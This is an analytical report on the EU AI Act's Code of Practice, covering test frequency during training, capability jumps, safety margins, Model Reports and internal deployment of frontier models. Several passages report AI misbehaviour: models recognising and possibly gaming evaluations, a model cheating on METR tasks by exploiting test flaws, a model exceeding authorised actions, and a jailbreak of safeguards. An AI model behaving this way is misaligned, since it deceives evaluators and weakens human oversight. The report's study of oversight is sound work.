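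One advantage for testers is that the curve becomes predictable after the earliest part of a run. Khatri and colleagues fitted their curve to a test every 100 training steps, with 16 answers to each of 1,000 held-out problems. Tan and colleagues, in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025), used the early steps of a mathematics training run to forecast the rest. Both groups tested their forecasts on problems like those in training.

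Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, tested other kinds of problem. They trained one copy of Qwen3-14B, an open model from Alibaba, on 48,000 mathematics problems and another on the same problems plus 5,000 coding problems. They fitted curves to the first 200 training steps to forecast later results, then continued both runs to step 350, which nearly doubled the compute. Mathematics results followed the forecasts. Coding and planning results strayed further from them, and individual benchmarks strayed more than their average. When they gave the same mathematics training to Gemma, an open model from Google, its results on many tasks outside mathematics moved in the opposite direction from Qwen's.

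The models were mid-sized and the runs short, but the pattern is a problem for the Code. A company that trains a model on mathematics and programming does not usually train it to help with biological weapons. If the model gains that ability as a side effect, that is the kind of gain these forecasts predict worst.

### Long plateaus and rare successes

During training, a model can go through a long phase in which it produces almost no complete solutions to a type of task, then improve abruptly. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports this for models with 4 and 14 billion parameters on programming puzzles, and for the smaller model on code that simulates bouncing balls.

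*On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) offers an explanation, a theorem that holds under simplifying assumptions. A model in training solves the short tasks first. On longer tasks it earns almost no reward, mostly from lucky guesses that teach it little. But practice on the short tasks keeps improving the skills that the long tasks need, even after scores on the short tasks have stopped rising. Once the model can complete a longer task reliably enough to earn reward, it quickly masters tasks of that length. A company that tested only the long tasks would not see this improvement until the scores jumped.

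How far this carries over to frontier models is uncertain. The experiments used narrow tasks and gave credit only for complete solutions, so part of the jump may be the scoring effect that Schaeffer and colleagues described. A frontier model also trains on many kinds of task at once, and jumps at different times could average out into a smooth curve. The general score would then look reassuring, even though a jump in one dangerous skill would be as hard to foresee as before.

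A jump can also occur when a model begins to succeed often at problems it used to solve rarely. Cheng and colleagues compared how often a model solves a problem in one attempt with how often it solves it at least once in 1,024 attempts. On BoxNet, a puzzle the original Qwen model rarely solved, training in mathematics raised the single-attempt rate from 3.8% to 9.9% and the 1,024-attempt rate from 34% to 51%. On many other tests, especially in mathematics, the single-attempt rate rose while the 1,024-attempt rate fell. They argue that reinforcement learning largely changes how often a model picks strategies it already has. About 13% of the trained model's answers used an approach that did not appear in 16 answers from the original, but the original may have used those approaches occasionally, since 16 is a small sample.

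The number of times a company runs a test affects whether it notices a new ability early. A model that succeeds on average once in 1,000 attempts has about a 1% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts and a 64% chance in 1,024. If further training makes the successful strategy ten or a hundred times more common, the ability can seem to appear suddenly in a small test, when a large one would probably have detected it earlier.

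Predicting when a jump will happen is even harder, because the timing can differ between runs that follow the same recipe. A company therefore cannot simply rely on the timing in its previous run. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) tested checkpoints throughout reinforcement learning for a tendency to give dangerous advice, using 256 questions that were not in the training set. The behaviour appeared at different points in runs that differed only in their random starting settings, or seeds.

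*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) claims the opposite, that a developer can forecast when a capability will emerge in each individual run. Its method fixes a warning signal in advance, tests it blind, and counts false alarms on runs that the researchers deliberately made unable to learn the skill. None of these 18 runs set off an alarm, but with so few runs, the true rate of false alarms could be as high as 15%. The larger obstacle for a frontier developer is that the method needs many runs to calibrate, and a company does its biggest training run only once.

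### Two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has published results for two checkpoints of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. These results are the closest public evidence of how much capability a frontier model can gain between tests.

The first result, from April 2026, is in AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. AISI built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones", in which an attacker who already has a foothold must complete 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely. AISI estimated that a human would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview, with up to 100 million tokens per attempt, was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

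In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported on a newer checkpoint, which completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts. It also completed a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, which the earlier checkpoint had never done. AISI concluded that notable capability jumps do not always require a new model release.

One completed attack in ten attempts is enough to prove that a model can attack a network like this one, which had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. But ten attempts give a poor estimate of how often the model succeeds, and ten failures are an even worse basis for saying that it can't. The table shows the range of true success rates consistent with each result, assuming independent attempts.

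| Completed attempts out of 10 | True success rates that fit the result (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% to 31% |
| 3 | 7% to 65% |
| 6 | 26% to 88% |

The ranges for three and six successes overlap widely. If the two checkpoints were equally capable, a difference this large in either direction would still occur about 37% of the time. Results from the Cooling Tower simulation strengthen the case for a real gain. If AISI also gave the earlier checkpoint ten attempts at that simulation, chance would produce a combined difference this large only about 7% of the time. To tell a 30% success rate from a 60% one with reasonable confidence, a tester would need about 42 attempts, or up to 4.2 billion tokens, for each checkpoint.

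A success rate can also double without a large change in the model. If all 32 steps were equally hard and any failure ended the attempt, completion rates of 30% and 60% would correspond to success on 96.3% and 98.4% of individual steps. Real steps differ in difficulty and a model can often try again, but the calculation shows how a gain of two percentage points in per-step reliability can double the number of successful attacks. Partial credit again gave an earlier warning, because Claude Opus 4.6 already got halfway through the steps on average, while no model before Mythos Preview completed an attack.

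AISI does not state how much training separated the two checkpoints, or what kind. The comparison therefore cannot show whether testing at every doubling of compute, every two weeks or after each phase of post-training would have been frequent enough.

A model's tendencies, like its capabilities, can shift between checkpoints. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, reported that signs of evaluation awareness (a model's recognition that it is being tested) rose from 2% to 20.6% during one OpenAI training run. The Code requires companies to define their risk tiers by capabilities but makes tendencies optional, so a company whose tests follow its tiers could miss such a change. A report by the JRC, the European Commission's in-house research centre, proposes a "dual-trigger" approach combining capability triggers with safety benchmarks.

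### Whether the safety margin covers the gap

Measure 4.1 of the Code addresses capability gains between tests by requiring a safety margin. When signatories decide whether a risk is acceptable, they must allow for factors such as capability improvements after the assessment, tests that failed to bring out a model's full ability, and the historical accuracy of similar assessments.

In principle, a company can allow for unmeasured capability gains between tests by acting well before the model reaches a risk tier. The safety margin has to cover the most the model could plausibly gain before the next test, plus the measurement error in the current test. More frequent tests reduce the possible gain and larger tests reduce the error, so a company that tests more can justify a narrower margin.

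A company that set a tier at a 50% completion rate on AISI's 32-step attack, and decided to act at 30%, would have acted on the April result, which was exactly 30%, before the May result exceeded the tier. But a model whose true rate is 30% completes two or fewer attempts out of ten about 38% of the time. In those cases the company would have carried on and learned only at the next test that the model had passed the tier.

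Samwald and colleagues require only that the margin be "appropriate", with no minimum size or method for calculating one. Google DeepMind's principle that less predictable gains call for wider margins is a good start. Its framework also ties a margin to the next test by setting alert thresholds meant to flag when a model could reach a critical level before then. Yet *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored it at 10% for evaluation frequency, because the framework did not explain what the company's "safety buffer" was or what determined how often the tests ran.

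Signatories have to be more open with the AI Office, since the Model Report must give details of the margins. But the report is due when the model goes on the market, after the training that the margins were meant to cover. The Code is also unclear about whether the margin applies to a light test halfway through a run, because the margin is part of deciding whether risks are acceptable, and the Code doesn't set a time during training for that decision.

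The words "historical accuracy" are the most useful part of the measure. At every checkpoint, a company could record what it expected the next test to show, then compare this with the result. The largest gain it had failed to predict would be a sensible minimum for the margin. This would take very little work and give the AI Office a concrete record to check.

### Forecasts of the next tier

Measure 1.1 requires a company to forecast when it will reach its next risk tier. The forecast can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and the company has to explain its assumptions and uncertainties. The company may draw on forecasts produced jointly with other providers.

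Forecasters have tended to underestimate how fast AI capabilities improve. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), professional forecasters predicted in 2021 that the best model would score 12.7% on MATH, a set of competition problems, by June 2022. Many thought a score above 20% was extremely unlikely, but the actual result was much higher than they predicted. On FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems published in November 2024, the best score rose from 2% to 25% within months.

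The rate of progress in cyber skills has also changed. AISI estimated in November 2025 that the length of hacking task models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then both did much better than either trend. A model that can handle one-hour tasks is three doublings away from an eight-hour tier, which would take 24 months on the November trend and about 14 on the February trend. A Framework written in November would have been badly out of date by spring, well before its 12-month review, although the Code requires earlier updates when a model's capabilities change materially.

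Broader indices give steadier trends but less detail. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts many benchmarks on one scale and finds that the frontier has been rising by 0.55 units a year. The top ten models are within about 0.2 units of each other, or about four months of progress at that rate. But a company cannot use a general index to predict when a model will cross a tier for biological weapons, and the paper warns that a slowdown in compute growth could break the trend. The data behind such forecasts also has problems. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) began as an attempt to forecast capability milestones but became an audit of the evidence, because records seldom connected a system's compute to its capabilities and new versions of benchmarks did not always keep the same scale.

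Even a good forecast of this kind would be too coarse to replace a test. It predicts when a company will have a certain kind of model on a scale of months or years, while tests are days or weeks apart. It is useful for planning, so a company that thinks its next run has a one-in-three chance of crossing a tier should test that run more often and have the stronger safeguards ready before it starts. Before the Act existed, *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) proposed studying weaker models, forecasting the results of the planned run, then testing at regular intervals during it. The Code requires the forecast and the tests, but does not require a company to space the tests according to the forecast.

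### Frequent automated tests

Short tests come closest to closing the gap, because nothing in the Code prevents a signatory from running them every day. Reinforcement learning researchers already test their models every 100 steps, and a company could run a fixed set of chemistry or hacking questions on the same schedule. A jump in a skill that a short test can measure would then be unlikely to go unnoticed.

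Testing for the most worrying skills takes a lot of compute. Ten attempts at AISI's simulated attack can take a billion tokens. AISI also runs short hacking tasks with a limit of 2.5 million tokens each, but these now barely distinguish the best models. Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks every time. AISI kept the token limit so that it could compare models over time, and acknowledges that the limit understates what they can do. In its larger simulations, performance was still improving at 100 million tokens, so a daily test with a small token limit could miss an ability that a patient attacker would find.

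A company also has to work out how much danger a benchmark score indicates. The most direct method is a controlled study of whether people do better at a harmful task with the model than without it, but *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) notes that these studies can take months while models advance from week to week. It proposes using older models to estimate how changes in benchmark scores translate into extra harmful ability, then applying that estimate to new models. A company could then estimate risk from a quick test, as long as the relationship held for the new model. The estimate would be least trustworthy when the company needed it most, after a model had gained a new kind of skill.

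Quick tests are also less reliable when a model can tell it is being tested. The Code's requirement to minimise the risk of a model hiding its abilities is in Appendix 3, which companies may skip for light tests. If a model increasingly recognises tests during a training run, its scores could stay flat while its abilities grow, and running the same test more often would not correct the error. A company could reduce this risk by occasionally running a few thorough tests to check that its daily tests still track what the model can do.

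Saved checkpoints let a company look for a capability jump that it missed at the time. If a test shows a large gain, the company can test the checkpoints saved since the previous test to work out when the gain occurred, and use the result to decide how wide its next margin should be. But it cannot protect the model after the fact for the days when staff were already using it, or a thief could have copied it, under safeguards meant for a weaker one.

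## What must be finished before a model goes on the market?

Before a signatory places a model on the EU market, it must complete a full assessment and decide that the systemic risks are acceptable. It must also have a Model Report ready that explains the decision to the AI Office. The Code sets no earlier deadline for the assessment, so a company could finish it and release the model on the same day. *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*, a briefing by the law firm CMS, puts the deadline two weeks before release, but in the Code that deadline applies only to the Framework.

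### From a list of risks to a decision

The signatory starts the assessment by listing possible risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, using research, incidents and near misses, and what it knows about similar models. It keeps those that are specific to the most capable models, would significantly affect the EU market, and could spread at scale. It always includes the four risks that the Code names, including cyber offence. For each risk, it then writes scenarios of how the harm could come about.

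The scenarios affect the schedule because the tests depend on them. If a scenario involves a criminal group with some hacking experience, the testers must get at least as much out of the model as that group could. If a company writes its scenarios late, its earlier tests may have assumed a weaker attacker than the scenarios describe.

Analysing the risks usually takes longest. Some of the work, such as reviewing the literature, forecasting trends and interviewing experts, doesn't depend on the model and can begin months ahead. The signatory also has to run state-of-the-art evaluations, including open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour. It uses the results to model how each scenario would unfold and to estimate how likely and severe the harm would be. The estimate can be a single word such as "moderate" or a range of probabilities with a range of damage in euros, so two companies could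 assess the same risk and produce estimates that the AI Office can't compare.

The signatory then checks each risk, and the overall risk, against the criteria in its Framework, with a safety margin. Signatories choose their own criteria and may update their Frameworks at any time, as long as they tell the AI Office. CSET therefore goes a little too far in arguing that fixing the criteria in advance stops a company from adjusting its tolerance shortly before a release.

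Measure 4.2 requires the company to act before proceeding if the risks are unacceptable or it can foresee that they soon will be. It can hold the model back, restrict who may use it or add safeguards, and it must then repeat the assessment, starting with identifying the risks.

When signatories repeat an assessment, Measure 1.2 allows them to reuse parts of earlier assessments of the model that are "still appropriate". If a company adds a filter for hacking requests, for example, its results on biological weapons may still hold, but it has to test the filter. This makes fixing a problem found late less work, which is a good incentive. But a company could keep reusing a result through many small changes that together make it out of date. The company decides first whether a result still applies, although the Model Report must show how scores compare across versions of the model, which should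 make old results easier to spot.

### The Model Report and its three-week extension

In a Model Report, the signatory must describe how it built the model, which versions it will release and how it expects people to use them. It must include the instructions that tell the model how to behave. It must also explain why the risks are acceptable, how it decided to proceed, and under what foreseeable conditions its reasoning would no longer hold. The report must contain all relevant evaluation results, at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and any available reports by outside evaluators. It must also give a general description of how the signatory plans to develop the model over the next six months.

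Under Measure 7.7, the AI Office must have access to this report by the time the company places the model on the market. The company may redact only what national security law requires. It does not have to wait for the Office to read the report or approve the release, so the Office may first read the report on the day customers start using the model. After the release, the Office can demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures, powers it has had since August 2026 (Martino Lena, 2026, *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’*).

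A signatory may also deliver the report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith and it sends an interim report without delay. The interim report contains the company's reasons for proceeding and any information about changes in the wider risk landscape, such as a new training method that other developers could copy. It can leave out the evaluation results, the samples and the outside evaluators' reports, so the AI Office may not have most of the evidence for the company's reasons until the full report arrives.

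The extension gives a company more time to finish the document, but the company must still complete the assessment before release. Writing up months of testing takes time, and delaying a safe model over an unfinished appendix would make little sense. The extension is harder to justify when a company publishes a model's weights for anyone to download, because it cannot recall the copies if the AI Office finds a serious flaw in the evidence three weeks later. The Code has no separate rule for this case, so the AI Office would have to consider it when deciding whether to accept a delay.

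Martino Lena argues that providers make important choices that they don't have to disclose as choices, including what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make these choices visible without dictating them. The Code already covers part of this for signatories, who must explain in the Model Report how they decided to proceed and keep a record of key decisions that the AI Office can request. But no measure expressly requires a company to explain why it stopped testing when it did, which is the decision a release date is most likely to influence.

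### How much time a proper test needs

The evaluations in a full assessment must meet the standards in Appendix 3, but the light tests during training do not have to. How long the assessment takes depends largely on three of these standards, which cover elicitation, time for the testers and outside evaluators.

Elicitation must be at least state of the art. Testers may need to fine-tune the model, give it tools or let it work longer on each answer, and they must try to minimise the risk that it hides its abilities. Tests must also match the setting in which people will use the model. If the company plans to sell it as an agent that can browse the web and run code, testing it only on answering questions is not enough. Where appropriate, testers also get the version with the fewest safeguards, because a refusal to answer a question about explosives is little evidence of whether the model knows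 the answer.

The company must separately test whether its safeguards work, including against people who try to break them. Developers often adjust safeguards until shortly before launch, so these tests tend to come last. A company can save time by first measuring what the model can do without safeguards, then testing the safeguards once they are nearly final.

The Code gives only one figure for the length of an evaluation, 20 business days. It appears as an example in Appendix 3.4, where Samwald and colleagues write that a period of at least this length "is appropriate for most systemic risks and model evaluation methods". The period covers designing or adapting a test, debugging it, running it and analysing the results. It is not a legal minimum. A company that reuses a familiar test may need less time, but one that gave its testers five days for a new kind of test would have to explain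 why its case was unusual.

Evaluations of different risks can run in parallel, so four risks don't need 80 days. The same standard on time applies to outside evaluators, whom a signatory must normally involve in addition to its own team. If an early search finds no qualified evaluators, the signatory may proceed without them, but it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable. Appendix 3.5 gives the example of a public call that stays open for 20 business days. A company that ran such a call and then gave the evaluators another 20 business days would need eight weeks, plus time to choose them and sign contracts.

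Signatories also don't need outside evaluators if a model is "similarly safe or safer" than an accepted reference model. To qualify, the model must score no higher than the reference model on light benchmarks, apart from immaterial differences. The company must also foresee no materially different risk scenario and know of nothing else that would materially increase the risk. The exemption applies separately to each systemic risk, and the company must still complete a full assessment before release.

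The criteria for qualified and independent evaluators are still partly unsettled. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* summarises a workshop on 15 July 2026, at which the AI Office presented experts from 19 organisations with a proposal for scoring evaluators. The scores would cover expertise and freedom from the provider's financial, managerial or operational influence. The Office published the report on 21 October, more than 11 weeks after it gained the power to fine, and describes the views in it as subject to change. A company that chose its evaluators in the summer had only the Code's general criteria to guide it.

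### One model, two very different scores

Even a careful evaluation can leave the main question unanswered. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours if attempts in which the model cheated, for instance by exploiting a flaw in a test, counted as failures, and at more than 270 hours if they counted as successes.

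The higher figure is about 24 times the lower one, or more than four and a half doublings. METR estimated in *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) that the time horizon had been doubling every 89 days since 2024. At that pace, the gap between the two figures represents more than a year of progress. METR did not consider its June figures robust, and it regards any measurement above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks. The 270-hour figure is therefore better evidence that the model was too capable for the test to measure than that it could do seven weeks of human work.

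If a company had set a risk tier at 40 hours, one working week, the same attempts would put the model well below the tier under one scoring rule and far above it under another. Neither rule is clearly right. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure may understate the model's abilities, because it might also have been able to do the task honestly. Counting the attempt as a success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. The cheating is also evidence about the risk of loss of control, because a model that looks for ways around a test may do the same with other restrictions.

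The best response is to fix the flaw and rerun the test, which is one reason debugging is part of the 20 business days. If the company finds the cheating only when it reads the results in the last week, it must choose between a delay and an uncertain result. It could reasonably treat the model as having reached the tier until a better test shows otherwise.

The AI Office would struggle to spot the problem from the samples in a Model Report alone. If a model cheats in one attempt in ten, five random samples have a 59% chance of containing no cheating. The Office can request more samples, and companies must describe how they scored each evaluation, but it has to know what to look for.

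### Which version does the company assess?

The version a company tests is often not exactly the one it releases. Training and safety work can continue until launch, while a thorough evaluation takes about four weeks. The Code does not require a company to freeze a model before testing it or to rerun every test on the final version.

The Code's glossary defines "model" broadly. In a risk assessment, the term covers all the versions that together make up the risk, including the most advanced ones, their counterparts with few or no safeguards, and those in wide use. A company therefore can't test only the mildest version it intends to sell. If a stronger version appears in the last weeks before release, the assessment has to take it into account.

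A company will probably test a nearly finished version and argue that later changes are too small to matter. The rule on reusing results that are still appropriate allows this if the argument is true. That can't be assumed, given the apparent gain between AISI's two tests of Claude Mythos Preview.

A company could instead stop capability training when the evaluations begin and change only the safeguards from then on. It would lose about a month of improvement before each release. It would lose less by continuing to train and repeating the most sensitive tests on the final version, with enough attempts to detect a real difference. Either approach would give the company evidence to include in its Model Report, rather than only a statement that nothing important has changed.

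### When limited access counts as release

The deadline for all this work is the day the company places the model on the EU market. The European Commission defines this as the first time the model is available there, whether by download, cloud service, or API (an interface that lets other software use the model). The law firm Freshfields adds that access must be part of a commercial activity, even if it is free, and that copying a model onto a customer's own infrastructure also counts. Neither definition sets a minimum number of users, so a company that gives one European business early access to a model may have placed the model on the market, even if the public launch is months away.

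A company must finish the full assessment before the first release stage that reaches a customer in the EU. The Code encourages staged access as a safeguard. For example, a company might start with a few vetted users and widen access as it learns how they use the model. But the company can't use the first EU stage to gather evidence it needed for the assessment.

It can be hard to tell when a model has gone on the market, as the case of Claude Mythos Preview shows. In April 2026 Anthropic gave the model to roughly 50 organisations through Project Glasswing, a programme to find and fix flaws in important software, but did not release it to the public. RTÉ's *Anthropic talks to EU, including on its cyber security models, Commission says* reported the European Commission's position that Anthropic's cyber models were not yet available in the EU. A Commission spokesman added that the Code requires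 signatories to assess risks from a service that "may or may not be offered in Europe". On this view, Anthropic had to keep assessing the model, but the deadlines tied to release had not yet arrived.

Laura Caroli, who worked on drafting the AI Act, said the EU had been sidelined because Anthropic hadn't released Claude Mythos on the market. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*, which reports her comment, notes that some internal use can count as placing a model on the market. CMS thought Anthropic could probably rely on the Act's exemption for research, testing and development before release, though that exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions.

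The case for that exemption weakened over time. On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries would get access. By then, the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their software, and many were using the model to write the fixes. That work looks more like ordinary use of a product than a test of one. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reported that Anthropic declined to name the new participants. If even one of them was an EU company using the model through an API, Anthropic had probably placed the model on the EU market by the Commission's definition.

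Reports about ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, don't settle the question. CEPS's *Why we have six months to regulate the AI that Europe isn’t* (2026), a think-tank commentary from 17 June, listed ENISA among the organisations with access to Mythos. But Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) reported in September that ENISA had only just received access, after months of negotiation, and that the access was to a successor called Mythos 5. The later report quotes the Commission directly and is more reliable. In any case, giving a model to a public agency for testing is probably not a commercial activity.

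Mythos Preview was therefore probably not on the EU market in April and May. Outsiders can't tell whether it was on the market from June onwards. The AI Office could settle the matter by asking Anthropic for the list of participants.

Releasing one version of a model to the public can also require the provider to assess a version with restricted access. According to CEPS, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public in June as a version of Mythos with guardrails. If Fable 5 was available in the EU, the glossary's definition would require Anthropic to assess the version without guardrails too, even though only selected partners could use it.

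On 2 June Anthropic wrote that it had yet to develop safeguards strong enough for general access to abilities at the level of Mythos. A CEPS commentary dated 17 June described the release of Fable 5 and its withdrawal three days later. Fewer than twenty business days separate those dates, so Anthropic must have begun testing Fable 5's safeguards before 2 June or tested them in less than twenty business days. The US government ordered the withdrawal because of a claimed jailbreak, a way of getting a model past its safeguards. If the claim was right, any pre-release finding that the safeguards were adequate was disproved within three days of release.

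### GPT-6 Astra and the release that did not happen

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI warned that it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cyber capability, the highest in its own safety policy. It also paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). It released the model less than four weeks after the warning. On 31 July, a week before the warning, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) reported OpenAI's account of how its safety work follows the Code.

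On 18 August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed Astra as its first model at the Critical level. Two days later it began giving access to a limited set of organisations, and paying ChatGPT users were due to follow within days. Axios's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities.

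There were 18 full working days between the warning and the first access, two fewer than the Code's example for a single evaluation, so OpenAI couldn't have designed and finished a new evaluation of that length after the warning. But it must already have had some evidence to issue the warning, and it may have been testing for weeks, so the dates don't show that it rushed the assessment. The final decision seems to have depended mostly on safeguards, since OpenAI released the model despite raising its estimate of the model's abilities.

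Measure 4.2 allows this result, because a company may release a model with dangerous abilities if its safeguards make the remaining risk acceptable. The most important question for the AI Office is then whether people can break the safeguards, and the answer can change quickly as attackers try new methods. Pausing part of the training may have helped, because testers can work with more confidence on a model that isn't changing.

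The EU deadline for the full Model Report depends on when the first European customer got access, which the public timeline does not show. If that was 3 September and OpenAI used the whole extension, the report would have been due on 24 September, when paying users could already have had the model for weeks. BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported on 11 September that ENISA was testing Astra as well as Mythos 5. The rollout had already begun by then, so OpenAI can't have had ENISA's complete findings when it decided to release Astra. The Code doesn't require a company to wait for a public agency, as long as it has involved its own qualified outside evaluators.

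By contrast, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, after internal tests in which the model did not reliably keep to what it was authorised to do, according to Reuters in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) also attributes the cancellation to safety concerns. Neither account shows that the Code played a part in the decision.

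The two models posed different kinds of problem. OpenAI could deal with Astra's hacking skills by refusing some requests and limiting who could make them. Vetting users helps much less with a model that exceeds its instructions, because it can cause harm even when a trustworthy person is using it for an ordinary task. Exceeding instructions is also a tendency rather than a capability, so a company with tiers based only on capabilities could have found GPT-6.1 Astra no more dangerous than its predecessor. It would then have needed its judgement of the overall risk to stop the release.

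OpenAI did not owe the AI Office a Model Report on GPT-6.1 Astra because it did not release the model. The Office receives detailed evidence about models that companies judge safe enough to sell, but the Code requires no equivalent report on a model that fails its assessment before release. Such a model can remain in use inside the company. Measure 4.2 applies to development and use as well as sale, so a signatory that decides not to release a model must also decide whether its staff can safely keep working with it.

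## Are models covered while they are tested and used inside the company?

Lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies to a model that has not been released outside the company. A model can stay internal for a long time before release. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before its public release, and that Anthropic's staff used versions of Claude Opus 4.6 more and more widely during the later stages of its training. "Internal deployment" also covers models that a company never releases, which staff may use for legal work or personnel matters, or to design and train the next model.

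### What the Act leaves out

The definition of a general-purpose AI model in Article 3(63) leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. A model outside the definition can't be a general-purpose model with systemic risk, so Article 55 would not apply to it. Article 2(8) similarly excludes research, testing and development activity before a company places a model on the market or puts it into service. Article 2(6) excludes models that a company developed and uses solely for scientific research and development.

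Under Recital 97, the duties do not apply when a company uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. But models with systemic risk should "always be subject to the relevant obligations" under the same recital. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of questions and answers, also limits the exception to models without systemic risk, so a company can't use it for a frontier model.

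The recital then restates the research exclusion more narrowly, limiting it to models used for the "sole purpose" of research, development and prototyping. Under that wording, a company would lose the exclusion for an unreleased model once its staff also used it to draft contracts. But Article 3(63) does not contain the word "sole". A recital cannot override an article, although it can help to interpret one.

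Other provisions suggest that the duties start earlier. Article 55 requires providers to assess and mitigate risks that may stem from a model's development, as well as from its release and use. Recital 114 calls for evaluations, particularly before the first release, and for risk measures throughout the lifecycle. Under Recital 115, providers should report serious incidents caused by a model's development. Article 52 can require notification before training starts, which would make little sense if the Act did not yet cover the model.

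A company could answer that the word "development" in Article 55 still has a meaning if the duties begin only at release, because providers go on developing a model after that. It could also answer that early notification may simply give the AI Office time to prepare.

The Code (Samwald and colleagues) leaves less doubt that models are covered during internal testing and use. It requires the Framework to take account of the models that signatories are "developing, making available on the market, and/or using", and its glossary counts a signatory's own use as use. The Model Report must describe how the company has used the model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. The Code also lists the ability to automate AI research among the sources of systemic risk, and a company is likely to use a model with that ability internally first.

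But a voluntary code cannot extend the scope of the Act, and the Commission can fine a company only for conduct that breaches the Act. A signatory that ignored Measure 4.2 for an internal model could therefore argue that it had violated the code but not the Act.

### Four readings of the exclusion

Constantin (2026), in *AI must remain under human direction*, reports that lawyers who take the exclusion literally conclude that the Act does not apply to tests before release. This reading gives companies a clear starting date and spares them paperwork on experiments that lead nowhere. But it fits badly with how frontier developers now work, since staff can use a model daily for months while it still counts as a prototype. OpenAI's August 2026 statement, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, acknowledges that the risks of developing and testing models internally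 grow as models become more capable. These growing risks are a good reason to cover such models, but they don't change the wording of Article 3(63).

A second reading depends on whether the company eventually releases the model. Under Recital 97, the research exclusion does not affect the duty to comply when a company places the model on the market after the research. On this reading, release would also end the exclusion for the period before it, and the company would have to show that it had managed systemic risk since the start of the large pre-training run. Pistillo treats these pre-release duties separately from internal deployment, because they concern a model that the Act covers in any case.

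Under this second reading, the AI Office could check a company's work only after the model's release. A company that cancelled a release would never have had any duties, even if it cancelled because the model was too dangerous. But a company that spends heavily on a training run usually intends to sell the result, so it would have to act from the start as if the duties applied.

Pistillo explores a broader reading, in which a company can place a model on the market by giving it to its own staff. A model is on the market only if the company supplies it "in the course of a commercial activity", which the Act does not define. In the Blue Guide, the Commission's handbook on EU product rules, the phrase means providing goods in a business-related context, and in the EU's deforestation regulation it includes use in a trader's own business. If the same meaning applies to AI, a company supplies a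 model commercially when it gives the model to employees in an EU office for their work. Pistillo finds support in the Commission's guidelines, whose examples of placing a model on the market include using it for internal processes.

The argument that internal use is covered is easier to make for AI systems than for models. Under Article 3(11), a provider "puts into service" a system when it supplies the system for its own use in the EU. For general-purpose models, however, Article 2(1)(a) mentions only placing on the market, not putting into service. Apollo Research, the organisation behind Pistillo's analysis, acknowledges the objection that this omission suggests legislators did not mean to cover a provider's own use. The Blue Guide also supports Pistillo only in part, because it describes making a product available as an agreement between two or more persons, which does not fit a company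 and its own employees well.

Even on Pistillo's broad reading, the Act would not cover the research, testing and development that come before internal deployment. It would cover internal deployment itself, unless the company developed and deployed the model solely for scientific research. Apollo Research has described this boundary in two ways. In one version of its summary, it expressly places pre-training and post-training outside the Act. In the other, it gives only experimentation and planning as examples and claims that such activities do not trigger the Act by themselves, which leaves more room for duties during training.

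A company that uses its best model to build the next one could also claim the research exception by describing this work as scientific research and development. Yet this is the internal use that most worries Pistillo and others. But a model that the company also plans to sell was hardly developed for the sole purpose of science. California's Senate Bill 53 avoids the problem by requiring large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risk from the internal use of their frontier models.

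The fourth reading comes from a Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. The official said the Commission will not apply the rules while a model is being tested, but the Act applies if the model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. The official's example was the intrusion into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets.

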